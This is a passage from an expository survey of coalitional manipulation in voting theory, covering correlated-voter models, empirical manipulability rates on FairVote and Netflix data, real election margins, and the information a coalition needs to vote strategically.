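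Baharad and Neeman proved that, under every scoring rule, the chance that a coalition of fixed size can manipulate falls at least as fast as 1/√n when voters' preferences are locally correlated, as it does when they are independent. They assume that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking and that correlations with distant voters fade fast enough for their sum to be finite. By a version of the central limit theorem for dependent quantities, the gap between two options then still follows a bell curve whose width grows as √n, and only the constant changes. Any coalition much smaller than √n can therefore almost never manipulate the result.

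When voters are weakly dependent, there is also still a limit on how well more elaborate rules, such as the Ajtai–Linial construction, can resist coalitions. *Influences in Mixing Measures* (2023) extends the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial to such voters. In a fair two-option election, some coalition much larger than n/log n still has near-total influence under any rule where switching a vote to yes never makes yes lose.

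Voters also belong to neighbourhoods within towns within regions. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, analyse a tree in which every community contains k smaller ones, down to single voters. Each community leans towards +1 or −1, and each of its parts adopts the opposite lean with probability π. Each extra level between two voters and their smallest shared community multiplies their correlation by (1 − 2π)² and the number of voters at that distance by k. So S stays bounded if k(1 − 2π)² is below 1, and otherwise grows with the electorate.

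When each community has ten parts, the threshold is of order √n if the parts break away with probability π above 0.34. Below that, the threshold grows faster. At π = 0.15, for example, it grows roughly as n^0.84.

Gelman and colleagues chose 15 percent because it reproduces a pattern in US presidential votes by state from 1960 to 2000. If voters tossed coins, the winner's percentage margin would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, and would typically be 0.1 points in a state with a million voters. The best fit to the actual votes is n^−0.16, which gives a typical margin near 19 points, or 190,000 votes, in a state of that size. With a bell curve that wide, 1,000 people would reverse about 0.4 percent of losses.

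But that spread arises both because some states predictably have a clear favourite and because others swing unpredictably from one election to the next. For a simulation of the 2000 election, Gelman and colleagues estimated the swings separately, with standard deviations of 6 points for the nation, 2 for a region, 4 for a state and 9 for a congressional district. Even the smallest of these is at least 20 times the variation that coin tosses would produce among a million voters.

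We can't tell from the data which kind of correlation is at work. Gelman and colleagues also tried a model in which voters have continuous preferences that drift a little at every level of the tree. In that model, the variance of the margin falls linearly with log n, not as a power of n. The two curves look almost identical between 60,000 and 10 million voters. Gelman and colleagues warn against taking the parameters of either model too seriously.

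### When nobody knows how popular an option is

In the extreme case, A's support is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Kirsch, who credits the model to Philip Straffin, points out that a vote of 99 percent in favour is then as likely as one of 53 percent. The correlation between any two voters' choices is 1/3.

When B loses, A's lead is equally likely to be any size up to a million, so k people who all vote for B reverse a share k/n of B's losses. A coalition of 1,000 reverses 0.1 percent of them, compared with 68 percent when voters choose independently. It takes 500,000 people to reverse half. The threshold is now of order n, as it is with a clear favourite. Against a 52 to 48 favourite, 1,000 people have no realistic chance, but here they have a small chance that is proportional to their number.

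Impartial anonymous culture extends this idea to any number of options by making every possible tally of rankings equally likely. Baharad and Neeman explain it with an urn that starts with one ball for each of the m! rankings. Each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and puts it back with another ball for the same ranking. Without the extra ball, the model is impartial culture. With two options, the second voter agrees with the first with probability 2/3, which gives the correlation of 1/3.

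Voters drawn from such an urn are not "ergodic", the property Baharad and Neeman's theorem relies on. Baharad and Neeman suspected that they were but couldn't verify it. The first voter is as strongly correlated with the millionth as with the second, so S grows in proportion to n.

Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* (2006) proved that under impartial anonymous culture, where voters' preferences move together, the share of tallies that a coalition of k out of n voters can influence is at most a constant times k/n, compared with k/√n under impartial culture. The constant depends on the rule's points and the number of options. The bound holds for all scoring rules and for rules that eliminate options in stages, including instant-runoff voting.

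As in the earlier proofs, a coalition can have influence only if two options finish close together, here within 2wk points, where w is again the points for a first place. That leaves 4wk + 1 possible whole-number gaps, each corresponding to one linear equation that the tally must satisfy. Slinko shows by induction on the number of rankings that any such equation holds for at most a constant times 1/n of all tallies. Under impartial culture, the share is of order 1/√n because the tallies cluster around the centre.

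Slinko cites exact results by Pierre Favardin and colleagues for manipulation by a single voter when there are three options. With n voters, the chance that somebody can manipulate approaches 25/(12n) under Borda and 5/(4n) under Copeland's method. For an electorate of a million, these are about two in a million and one in a million, compared with a chance of the order of one in a thousand under impartial culture. Slinko conjectured that k/n is also the exact order for larger coalitions of k voters.

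When voters' preferences move together, as under impartial anonymous culture, even coalitions of unlimited size often cannot manipulate the election. With three options, the coalitional manipulation (CM) rate under this model tends to 7/24 (29 percent) for plurality, 3/16 (19 percent) for Copeland and about one half for Borda as the number of voters grows. Under impartial culture, where voters' preferences are independent, it tends to 100 percent for both plurality and Borda.

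The model becomes less extreme as options are added, because one extra ball matters less in an urn that starts with 120 than in one that starts with two. The correlation is 1/7 with three options and 1/121 with five. With five options and a million voters, the gap between two options' first-place votes is typically 57,000, compared with 632 under impartial culture. But the correlation doesn't shrink as the electorate grows, so the gap is still proportional to the number of voters.

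Adjusting the number of extra balls changes how much the voters agree. *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity* (Lepelley and Valognes, 2003) compares eight rules for three options at various levels of agreement. The rules' ranking by vulnerability depended heavily on the level chosen, but instant-runoff voting was the least open to manipulation by coalitions at every level.

### Why the correlation alone does not settle it

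The variance formula gives the typical lead, but a small coalition needs a near tie, and near ties can be much more likely in one model than in another with the same correlation. Suppose A's support is either 50.5 or 49.5 percent, with equal probability. The correlation is 0.0001, as in the third row of the table, but the lead is now always close to 10,000 votes, give or take 1,000. A coalition of 13,000 almost always succeeds, while a coalition of 1,000 essentially never does, instead of succeeding 8 percent of the time.

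A small coalition's effect depends on how likely A's support is to fall near 50 percent. When the shared swings are much larger than chance variation, a coalition reverses a share of about f × k/n of B's losses, where f is the density of A's support at exactly one half. If every level of support is equally likely, f is 1. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, f is about 80, which gives the 8 percent in the table. If support is always either 49.5 or 50.5 percent, f is zero.

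Voters who influence each other directly can produce leads of this two-sided kind. In Kirsch's second model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, each voter is drawn towards the average opinion of all the others with a strength J. Below J = 1, the typical lead is still of order √n, but multiplied by 1/√(1 − J), which is 2 at J = 0.75 and 10 at J = 0.99. Above J = 1, the lead is proportional to n. At J = 1.1, it is about half of the electorate, a 75 to 25 landslide that is equally likely to favour either option. A slight increase in mutual influence past J = 1 therefore raises the threshold from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands.

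Correlation can also lower the threshold. Suppose the million voters are 500,000 couples, and the partners' votes always cancel out. Then S is −1, the lead is always zero, and a single extra voter decides the election. The average correlation over all pairs of voters is only about minus one in a million.

### Xia's worst case

Since the true pattern of correlation is unknown, Xia asks how bad it could be. In this "semi-random" model, an election comes about in three steps:

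1. A distribution adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution over rankings, chosen from a given set. Different voters can get different distributions.
2. Each voter independently draws a ranking from the assigned distribution.
3. A contamination adversary, who sees all the votes, changes up to a fraction ψ of them.

The coalition then tries to manipulate the result. The adversaries are a way of finding the highest probability of successful manipulation that the assumptions allow, and don't represent real people.

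Xia gives an example under the Borda rule in which an adversary can create an expected tie from two distributions that each have a clear favourite. The first gives probability 1/4 to each of the rankings A > B > C, A > C > B and B > C > A, and 1/12 to each of the other three. The second swaps the two probabilities. If all voters draw from the first, A is the favourite, with an average of 1.17 points per ballot to B's 1 and C's 0.83. Under the second, C is the favourite by the same margin. But if the adversary assigns each distribution to half the voters, all three options average one point and the chance of manipulation is again of order k/√n.

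When the contamination adversary can't change any votes, the highest probability of any particular kind of manipulation, such as replacing A with B, behaves in one of four ways as the coalition grows:

| Behaviour | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | No profile allows the manipulation | Electing the last-placed option under veto |
| Exponentially small at every coalition size | The expected tally is out of reach even if every willing voter joins | Plurality with five options and θ = 0.3 in the perturbed culture |
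| Threshold of order √n | The adversary can make the expected result a tie | Borda with the two distributions above |
| Threshold of order n | A tie is impossible, but a large enough share of voters can overcome the lead | Plurality with five options and θ = 0.1 |

In the last case, the chance is exponentially small until the coalition reaches a certain share of the electorate, and then rises to its maximum. The theorem doesn't cover coalitions at exactly that share, and Xia notes that its constants may grow exponentially with the number of options.

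If the adversary can make all rankings equally likely on average, then under the common rules any level of contamination ψ above zero, however small, keeps the highest chance of manipulation above some fixed positive number, even for a single manipulator. In the coin-toss election, for example, an adversary who can change 0.2 percent of the million votes, or 2,000 ballots, can cancel any lead of up to 4,000 and leave the last voter to decide. More than 99.9 percent of these elections have leads that small.

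Xia says this adds strong, adversarial correlation between votes and so addresses the main weakness of models with independent voters. The result is a worst case, because the same 2,000 changed votes could instead push the lead further out of the coalition's reach, and the theorem gives no reason to expect real correlations to favour near ties. It does show that near-independence cannot guarantee protection against small coalitions if even a tiny fixed share of votes can be arranged. The model also assumes that before any contamination every voter has at least some minimum probability of holding each ranking, which rules out committed partisans.

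### How far to trust impartial culture

Impartial culture is unrealistic but remains the standard model. The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) finds that 54.6 percent of the papers it surveyed on ranked ballots use it. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) arranges simulated elections on a map so that similar ones lie close together. Impartial culture covers a relatively small area of the map, so experiments limited to it are likely to give biased results. It is also an extreme case for other problems. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman argue that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most likely under this model. Xia quotes Hannu Nurmi's view that both impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture "are poor proxies of political electorates".

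Recent work with other models is consistent with the results on correlation. *The Geometry of Coalition Power* (2026) studies elections with several winners and measures how many of them a coalition can replace. It uses the Mallows model, whose parameter runs from 0, where everyone has the same ranking, to 1, which is impartial culture. The coalition's power was almost the same for all values between 0.01 and 0.97, and grew roughly in proportion to the coalition's size. Its power rose at 0.98 and 0.99, but a coalition quickly reached the maximum possible number of replacements only at exactly 1.

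*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) tests a spatial model, but only for manipulation by single voters, not coalitions, when dividing a budget. The model places voters and candidates at random in a three-dimensional ball, so voters who approve of one candidate tend to approve of others nearby. Two of the rules were open to manipulation significantly less often under this model than when voters approved candidates at random.

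In Mallows and spatial models, voters are independent once the reference ranking or the candidates' positions are fixed. Their preferences are correlated because nobody knows the ranking or positions in advance. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, two candidates take random positions on it, and everyone votes for the nearer one. The candidate on the left gets everyone up to the midpoint between the two. The midpoint is most likely to be near the centre, where its density is 2, so f is 2. A coalition of 1,000 in a million then reverses about 0.2 percent of its candidate's losses, twice as many as when every level of support is equally likely.

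These examples don't show how well the thresholds for a clear favourite hold up under the same models. In July 2026, *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* still listed Mallows and spatial models among the robustness tests left for future work.

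## How often could real elections be manipulated, and by how many voters?

An election can be manipulable, but only by a coalition too large for anyone to assemble. Pritchard and Wilson therefore studied two separate questions under impartial culture: whether a manipulating coalition exists, and how many voters it would need. For real voters, simulations on their rankings estimate the CM rate, which is the share of elections that some coalition of any size could have changed in its favour. Studies of how close elections are give a rough estimate of how many voters that would take.

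### Ballots, film ratings and a search for coalitions

Much of the evidence on coalitional manipulation (CM) rates comes from François Durand of Nokia Bell Labs. Durand's *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* uses two collections of rankings from 2023 simulations.

One dataset comes from FairVote, an American organisation that promotes ranked ballots. FairVote gathered the ballots of 172 instant-runoff elections for offices such as mayor, sheriff and city councillor. Durand kept the 162 elections with at most 11 candidates, to limit computing time. These elections had between 1,560 and 299,107 voters, who could typically rank only three candidates.

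The other comes from Netflix, which released about 100 million film ratings, from one to five stars, for a prediction contest. Durand turned them into elections by treating films as candidates. A program picks the film with the most ratings, then the film that shares the most raters with it, and so on until it has between three and 11 films. The users who rated all of them are the voters, and their ratings determine their rankings. The program then sets those films aside and repeats this until fewer than 1,000 voters remain. This produced 2,243 profiles, the largest with 91,880 voters.

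Both sources contain many ties, because people give several films the same rating or leave candidates off their ballots. Durand adds a tiny random number to every score, which breaks the ties without changing any stated preference. Repeating this 62 times for each FairVote election and five times for each Netflix profile gives 10,044 and 11,215 profiles, respectively. The repetition averages out the effect of random tie-breaking, but the FairVote figures still come from only 162 real elections.

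Durand's software then looks for a manipulation in favour of each losing candidate. It removes the ballots of everybody who prefers that candidate to the sincere winner, and calculates the smallest number of new ballots that would make the candidate win. If at least that many people prefer the candidate, a coalition could have succeeded. In the 100-voter plurality election from the first section, 45 people voted for A, 35 for B and 20 for C, and C's supporters preferred B to A. To test B, the software removes the 55 ballots of B's and C's supporters, leaving A's 45. B then needs 46 new ballots to win, and 55 people prefer B to A, so the election is manipulable.

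For instant-runoff voting, Borda, maximin and several other rules, this minimum is NP-hard to compute, so the software calculates a lower and an upper bound. If 55 people are willing and the bounds are 50 and 60, it records the case as undecided. By 2026 Durand had improved the methods enough that few cases remained undecided. The largest undecided shares were about 5 percent for Dodgson's rule in both collections and 4 percent for Copeland's method on the FairVote ballots.

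### How often some coalition could have succeeded

The voting rule makes an enormous difference to the CM rate. For some rules the table gives a limit instead of an exact figure.

| Rule | FairVote elections | Netflix profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | at most 3.7% | at most 4.1% |
| Plurality | at most 63% | 80 to 95% |
| Black | close to 59% | close to 93% |
| Approval, range, STAR, Coombs | above 59% | above 93% |

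Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. Under approval voting, people vote for as many candidates as they like. Under range voting, they grade the candidates and the highest total wins. STAR adds a head-to-head vote between the two candidates with the highest totals.

The instant-runoff figures come from Durand, who also checked how often a super Condorcet winner explains the immunity. Such a candidate exists in 96.2 percent of the FairVote profiles and 94.1 percent of the Netflix profiles, which accounts for more than 99 percent of the immune FairVote cases and 98 percent of the immune Netflix cases. On the Netflix data, the coalitional manipulation (CM) rate stays below 12 percent for every number of candidates from three to 11, whereas under impartial culture it is already 50 percent with five.

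Six closely related variants of instant-runoff voting have CM rates within three percentage points of its own. The two-round system is the next best rule in both collections, but its rate is much higher. Nokia's *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents*, a summary of the Netflix results for general readers, puts it at over 40 percent. This figure understates how often the system can be manipulated when there are more than three candidates, because about a third of the profiles have only three, and in those it is equivalent to instant-runoff voting.

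A manipulation of an instant-runoff election can look simple. In Nokia's example, 45 voters rank the options A, B, C, another 40 rank them B, C, A, and 15 rank them C, A, B. C drops out first and A wins by 60 to 40. If B's supporters all rank C first instead, C beats A by 55 to 45, a result they prefer. Only 13 of the 40 need to switch, because B then has 27 first places to C's 28 and drops out, and the remaining 27 ballots pass to C. Elections like this one are rare in the data because A is such a weak winner. A would beat B head-to-head but lose to C, and that one defeat is enough for a coalition to succeed.

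Nearly every profile in both collections has a Condorcet winner, 99.98 percent for FairVote and 99.3 percent for Netflix. So what protects an election must be something stronger. Two kinds of strong favourite matter most:

- A majority favourite is the first choice of more than half the voters. No coalition can defeat one under plurality or instant-runoff voting.
- A resistant Condorcet winner has more than half the voters on their side against any two rivals at once, meaning that these voters prefer the candidate to both. Supporters of one rival can then never make the candidate appear to lose to the other, so every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is immune.

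A majority favourite exists in 37 percent of the FairVote profiles but only 5 percent of the Netflix ones. A resistant Condorcet winner exists in 41 percent and 7 percent, respectively. These differences are why most rules have lower CM rates on the FairVote ballots. The percentages also set the limits in the table. Plurality, for example, can't be manipulable in more than 100 − 37 = 63 percent of the FairVote profiles.

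The difference between the collections isn't surprising. Elections for sheriff or mayor often have a well-known front-runner, while Durand's method selects films that most people have seen, each of which probably has many fans.

CM rates also don't show how many of the losing films a coalition could elect. With 11 films, a coalition could elect on average about 0.3 of the ten losing films under instant-runoff voting, and almost any of them under plurality. Under the two-round system, the number rises from almost none with three films to about eight of the ten with 11.

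### Did the theory predict the order of the rules?

Perturbed culture is a model in which a share θ of voters adopts one reference ranking. Its thresholds imply an order of vulnerability among voting rules. Durand tested this order on five-candidate profiles by ranking the rules by threshold and by measured rate of coalitional manipulation (CM), treating differences below one percentage point as ties. The two rankings agreed closely in both collections, even though the rates themselves were very different.

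Rules with the same threshold also had nearly the same CM rate. Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young all work from head-to-head results and have a threshold of 1/7. In profiles with five or more candidates, their CM rates differed by less than half a percentage point in each collection.

The theory also predicted that the two-round system would lose its advantage over maximin once there were nine candidates. On the Netflix data, this happened at seven or eight.

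The thresholds did not predict every result. Coombs' rule was more manipulable than its threshold implied. Bucklin's rule, which elects the candidate with the best median rank, did worse than expected with three candidates and better with more. Veto and the related Kim–Roush rule had almost identical rates, close to the maximum, although their thresholds with five candidates are 1 and 3/5. Durand suspects that the model caused this mismatch, because its reference voters do not help the favourite under veto.

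This is good evidence for the order of the rules, and the model had no adjustable parameters to fit to the data. But it tests only the order. Nobody has measured a concentration θ for each real election and checked whether manipulation becomes impossible at the threshold the formula predicts.

### What if the coalition can only do something simple?

A CM rate counts every possible manipulation, including those that require members to cast different ballots in exact proportions. In the 2023 simulations, Durand also tested two simpler kinds. In a "unison" manipulation, all members cast the same ballot. In a "trivial" one, each member ranks the coalition's candidate first and the sincere winner last and keeps the others in their real order, so members only need to know who those two candidates are.

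Under many rules, a coalition does as well with the trivial manipulation as with a more complex one. Under Borda, the trivial manipulation worked in every profile where any manipulation worked. This is always true under plurality, because a coalition's best strategy is to have all its members vote for the same candidate.

Under instant-runoff voting, by contrast, a unison manipulation was possible in less than 2 percent of the profiles in either collection. Few of the FairVote profiles could be manipulated at all, and in more than three quarters of those, neither of the simple kinds of manipulation worked. The same was true of the two-round system and veto. Under veto, if every coalition member ranks the same rival last, another rival usually wins.

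STAR's CM rate was above 59 percent on the FairVote ballots, yet the trivial manipulation never succeeded there. On the Netflix data, it succeeded 80 percent of the time. How well a rule resists unsophisticated voters can therefore depend heavily on the electorate.

### The same question with opinion surveys

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman built elections from the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey in which German voters rate politicians on a numerical scale. They took 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, with a median of 1,012 respondents, and made an election out of every trio of politicians in each survey. This gave 126,637 three-candidate elections, most of them between people who never ran against one another.

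The table gives the share of these elections that some coalition could manipulate, next to the perturbed-culture threshold for three options.

| Rule | Manipulable elections | Threshold for θ |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 2.0% | 0 |
| Maximin | 15.4% | 0.14 |
| Baldwin | 15.6% | 0.14 |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 0.14 |
| Black | 23.1% | 0.25 |
| Coombs | 34.3% | 0.25 |
| Borda | 37.7% | 0.25 |
| Veto | 44.9% | 1 |

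How often the rules were manipulable follows the order of their thresholds here too, although rules with the same threshold differ more than in Durand's data. Black's rule and Borda have the same threshold, but Borda was manipulable much more often. Range voting, which has no threshold in this model, was manipulable in 82 percent of the elections.

Plurality can be manipulated far less often in the surveys than in the Netflix data, where the rate is 80 percent or more. Part of the reason is that plurality becomes more vulnerable as candidates are added, and the surveys provide only sets of three. The politicians in each set are also often far apart in popularity.

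Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated the exercise with American survey data from ten presidential election years and with four mathematical models. Across 54 voting rules, the German results had a correlation of 0.99 with the American ones, 0.98 with impartial anonymous culture and only 0.57 with impartial culture. Plurality's 22.5 percent is much closer to its limit under impartial anonymous culture (29 percent) than under impartial culture (100 percent). Impartial culture is clearly the wrong model for predicting how often real elections are open to manipulation by coalitions of any size.

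### Can we trust these ballots?

The FairVote ballots may already be strategic. If some supporters of a weak candidate switched to a stronger one before the count, the front-runners look more popular than they are and fewer voters remain who could still switch, so the measured CM rate may be too low. The evidence that instant-runoff voting seldom rewards a false ranking comes partly from these same ballots, so it can't settle the question on its own.

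The other sources help here because the people who supplied the data had different incentives. Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, built several million elections from the Netflix ratings before Durand did. They argue that Netflix users have a reason to rate films honestly, because it gets them better recommendations, and that random survey respondents have no such reason. Green-Armytage and colleagues defend their surveys by arguing that respondents had no obvious reason to lie. Neither argument is conclusive, but strategic voting, careless survey answers and film ratings would be unlikely to all favour the same voting rules by chance.

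Truncated ballots are a more serious problem for the exact rates. When a voter ranks only one candidate, Durand's method fills in the rest at random, which can add voters to a coalition who don't belong in it. Consider a plurality election with 10,000 voters in which A has 4,500 votes, B has 3,000 and C has 2,500. To win, B needs 1,501 of C's voters. Suppose that 1,100 of them prefer B to A, 400 prefer A to B, and the other 1,000 ranked only C. B's potential coalition of 1,100 is too small. Random completion will count about half of the 1,000 as preferring B, which raises the coalition to about 1,600 and makes the election count as manipulable. If all 1,000 actually preferred B to A but didn't record it, random completion would instead undercount the coalition. The number of majority favourites is unaffected because it depends only on first choices.

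Films also differ from candidates in that nobody campaigns for a film or loses anything if other people prefer a different one. With five grades and six or more films, every user must give at least two films the same number of stars. Breaking these ties at random pushes the profiles towards impartial culture, where most rules are almost always manipulable. The Netflix rates therefore probably overestimate how often political elections could be manipulated. I would treat them as a stress test, which instant-runoff voting passes and plurality fails.

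The FairVote sample is small. An instant-runoff CM rate of 3.7 percent is about six of the 162 elections, and another sample of the same size could easily have contained three or nine.

### How many voters would it take?

Durand's software also gives a rough measure of coalition size. For each losing candidate, it divides the number of voters who prefer the winner by the smallest number of ballots that would elect the loser against those voters' sincere ballots. The largest of these ratios is the election's "power index". In the 100-voter plurality election, suppose A's and B's supporters all rank C last. Then 80 voters prefer A to C, but they split 45 to 35, so 46 ballots are enough to elect C. The ratio is 1.7, so one voter in a united group counts for as much as 1.7 sincere voters. Under instant-runoff voting, the 80 voters' ballots would all end up with the same candidate, and C would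 need 81 ballots.

In both collections of real data, instant-runoff voting and its variants had average indices between 1.00 and 1.15. Under these rules, a coalition therefore needs nearly as many ballots as there are voters who oppose it. Other rules had higher averages, up to 5.93 for STAR on the Netflix data.

These counts include people who would have voted for the candidate anyway. The number who must change their ballots depends mainly on the winner's lead. Ordinary election results are the most useful evidence for estimating that number.

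*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) examines how the chance that a single vote decides an election depends on the number of voters, n. It starts from the formula f/n, where f is, as in the previous section, the density of a party's vote share at one half. If percentage margins shrink as electorates grow, as they would if voters tossed coins, f rises and the chance falls only as 1/√n. If margins don't depend on electorate size, f is constant and the chance falls as 1/n.

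They collected results from six kinds of election:

- presidential votes by state, 1960–2000
- lower houses of US state legislatures, 1984–90
- US state senates, 1984–90
- the US House of Representatives, 1896–1992
- the US Senate, 1988–96
- national elections in Europe, 1950–98

For each kind of election, Gelman and colleagues plotted the percentage margin against the number of voters, n, and fitted a curve proportional to n^a. If voters tossed coins, a would be −0.5, and if the margin didn't depend on the number of voters, a would be 0. The best fit for the presidential votes was the −0.16 mentioned in the previous section, and the other best fits were also closer to 0 than to −0.5. They summarise the pattern as roughly n^−0.1, which makes the chance of a decisive vote proportional to n^−0.9, or very nearly 1/n.

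A small coalition of k voters is about k times as likely as a single voter to change the result. If the electorate is 100 times as large, a coalition must be about 63 times as large to have the same chance. If voters tossed coins, it would only have to be ten times as large. In practice, a party's chance of changing the result therefore depends on the share of the electorate it can organise, and hardly at all on the square root of the electorate's size.

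Gelman and colleagues also tested whether shared swings in opinion explain why margins depart from the square-root rule. They took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts and shifted every year's results so that the national vote was tied. Then they shuffled the districts at random among the states, which removed any national, regional or state-wide swing but left each district's own result intact. In the shuffled states, the best fit was n^−0.494, almost exactly the square-root rule. However, the shuffling restored only the rate at which margins shrink. The districts were still lopsided, so the shuffled margins were much larger than coin tosses would produce.

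A fair test of how often a small coalition could change an election should consider how uncertain the result was beforehand, not just how close it was, because a wide margin may have been predictable. Gelman and colleagues draw on an earlier forecasting model for presidential elections that uses information available two months before the vote and has state-level errors of about 3.5 percentage points. Suppose such a forecast gives two candidates, A and B, exactly 50 percent each in a state with a million voters. The actual lead then has a standard deviation of about 70,000 votes. An extra 1,000 voters for B would reverse about 1 percent of B's losses, and reversing half would take about 47,000.

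Even when forecasts show a tied race, a coalition needs tens of thousands of people to affect the outcome, about 47√n, where n is the number of voters.

### Real margins beside the square root

Some elections do finish within √n. The margins below are from official results.

| Election | Votes cast | √n | Winner's lead | Lead divided by √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, US president, 1960 | 185,000 | 430 | 115 | 0.3 |
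| New Mexico, US president, 2000 | 599,000 | 774 | 366 | 0.5 |
| Florida, US president, 2000 | 5.96 million | 2,442 | 537 | 0.2 |
| Georgia, US president, 2020 | 5.0 million | 2,236 | 11,779 | 5.3 |
| UK referendum on EU membership, 2016 | 33.6 million | 5,792 | 1,269,501 | 219 |

In Florida in 2000, Ralph Nader received more than 97,000 votes. If 538 of those voters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, they could have given Gore the state and the presidency by voting for him. This would have been coalitional manipulation in the strict sense, by a group smaller than a quarter of √n.

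Georgia's 2020 election was close by any ordinary standard, with a lead of about a quarter of a percentage point. But if every voter had chosen by tossing a coin, a lead that large would occur less than once in a million elections. The Libertarian candidate, Jo Jorgensen, received about 62,000 votes there, and a coalition trying to elect Donald Trump would have needed nearly a fifth of those voters to switch to him. The British referendum had only two options, so nobody could have gained by voting insincerely, and its margin was 219 times √n.

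The curve that Gelman and colleagues fitted to presidential votes implies a lead below √n about 0.4 percent of the time in a state with a million voters. Their data cover 11 elections in 50 states, or 550 results, so we should expect two or three such leads. There were at least three, in Florida, New Mexico and Hawaii. If every voter had tossed a coin, we would expect about 375.

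## What must a coalition know and agree on?

In Florida in 2000, 538 of Ralph Nader's voters could have elected Al Gore by switching to him, but nobody knew before the count that 538 would be enough. The theorems about coalition size avoid this problem by assuming that the coalition knows every other ballot, that its members all vote as planned, and that nobody opposes it.

### What a poll can show

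A coalition that doesn't know the other ballots can run a poll. Suppose it questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters out of a million, who are split about evenly between A and B. The standard error of A's share is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Each vote that A gains is one that B loses, so the standard error of A's lead is twice as large, about 3.2 points or 32,000 votes. If the poll puts A 40,000 votes ahead, the true result could easily be anywhere from a 100,000-vote lead for A to a 20,000-vote lead for B.

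In an electorate of n = 1,000,000, a coalition of √n = 1,000 people needs to know the lead to within about 1,000 votes to tell whether it can change the result. If it polls a share f of the electorate, the error in its estimate of the lead is √n × √((1 − f)/f). This falls to 1,000 votes only when f is one half, so the coalition would have to poll 500,000 people.

If the poll shows an exact tie and the coalition knows nothing else, 1,000 extra votes for B reverse about 2.5 percent of B's losses, compared with 68 percent when voters toss fair coins. A coalition that knew the voters were tossing coins wouldn't need the poll, since the lead would almost certainly be within a few thousand votes. But a poll of 1,000 people can't distinguish that electorate from one split 51 to 49, where the lead is 20,000.

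### Acting without knowing the count

With two options and majority rule, this ignorance does no harm. A vote for B never hurts B, so the members, who prefer B, would vote for it whatever the count. At worst, they waste the effort of recruiting each other.

With three options, an insincere vote can backfire. Suppose 100 voters with the ranking B, A, C bury A under Borda, each moving a point from A to C. In an electorate of a million under impartial culture, the normal approximation gives these chances:

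| Honest result | Result after burying | For the buriers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, B less than 100 points behind | B wins | Better | 1.4% |
| A wins, C less than 200 points behind | C wins | Worse | 2.8% |
| B wins, C less than 100 points behind | C wins | Worse | 1.4% |

So blind burying is three times as likely to hurt these voters as to help them. The ratio is the same under plurality if 100 voters who rank C first, B second and A third vote for B instead of C, because they hurt themselves whenever C would have won narrowly.

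Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, study a voter who casts an insincere ballot only if it can never do worse than the honest one and sometimes does better. They prove that a voter with no information never has such a ballot under Borda, under any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, or, with at least 6(m − 2) other voters, under any scoring rule. Knowing who is currently winning doesn't help under most rules, but knowing the current scores can, because a voter whose favourite is too far behind can safely switch to another option.

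Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, calculate the fewest ballots a voter must know for an insincere vote to be both safe and potentially useful. With n voters and m options, this minimum is at least about n/m under every scoring rule and about n/2 under plurality. In a three-option election with a million voters, the voter must know 500,001 ballots under plurality but only about 333,000 under veto, because under veto the voter needs fewer ballots to rule an option out.

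Under the strict standard behind these figures, a vote is unsafe if any possible set of unknown ballots, however unlikely, would make it backfire. If a random poll of 1,000 gives A and B 40 percent each and C 20 percent, C trails by more than eight standard errors. C's supporters can then move to whichever of A and B they prefer, without knowing whether the lead between those two is 500 votes or 50,000. The poll is too coarse to measure a lead of around √n votes, but it can identify a hopeless option. Under impartial culture, no option is hopeless and the poll can't even establish the order of the options.

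Voters who accept some risk can also gain by voting strategically with limited information, at least in small elections. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024), neural networks learned to do this from summaries such as the head-to-head margins, in elections with 5 to 21 voters. Their average gain depended heavily on the voting rule.

Missing information can also make a manipulation harder to compute. Conitzer and colleagues prove that, under Borda, deciding whether a safe and useful insincere vote exists is NP-hard even if the voter is missing at most four pairwise comparisons from each ballot. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) reports similar results for coalitions under many rules. But as with full information, the proof for Borda lets the number of options grow without limit, and the problem stays easy for plurality and veto.

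### How many will follow?

A coalition that knows every ballot must still coordinate its votes. In *Non-dictatorial Social Choice Rules Are Safely Manipulable*, Slinko and White list the obstacles for a group of order √n. Its members must find each other, a coordinator must work out who should cast which ballot and tell each of them privately, and there is no obvious way to make them obey. For example, in the earlier Borda election where C was only 400 points behind B, the 800 buriers elect C, their last choice, if the other 201 members don't take part.

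Slinko and White therefore study a simpler way to organise. A public figure calls on like-minded supporters to cast a particular insincere ballot, and an unknown number of them do so while everyone else votes honestly. The call is safe if, however many supporters follow it, they never like the result less than the honest one.

Slinko and White give an example in which 94 voters use Borda. Honest votes give B 99 points, A 96 and C 87. Seventeen voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and each of them who votes A, C, B instead moves a point from B to C. If four to eight of them do this, A wins. If ten or more do, C, their last choice, wins. Slinko and White call this overshooting.

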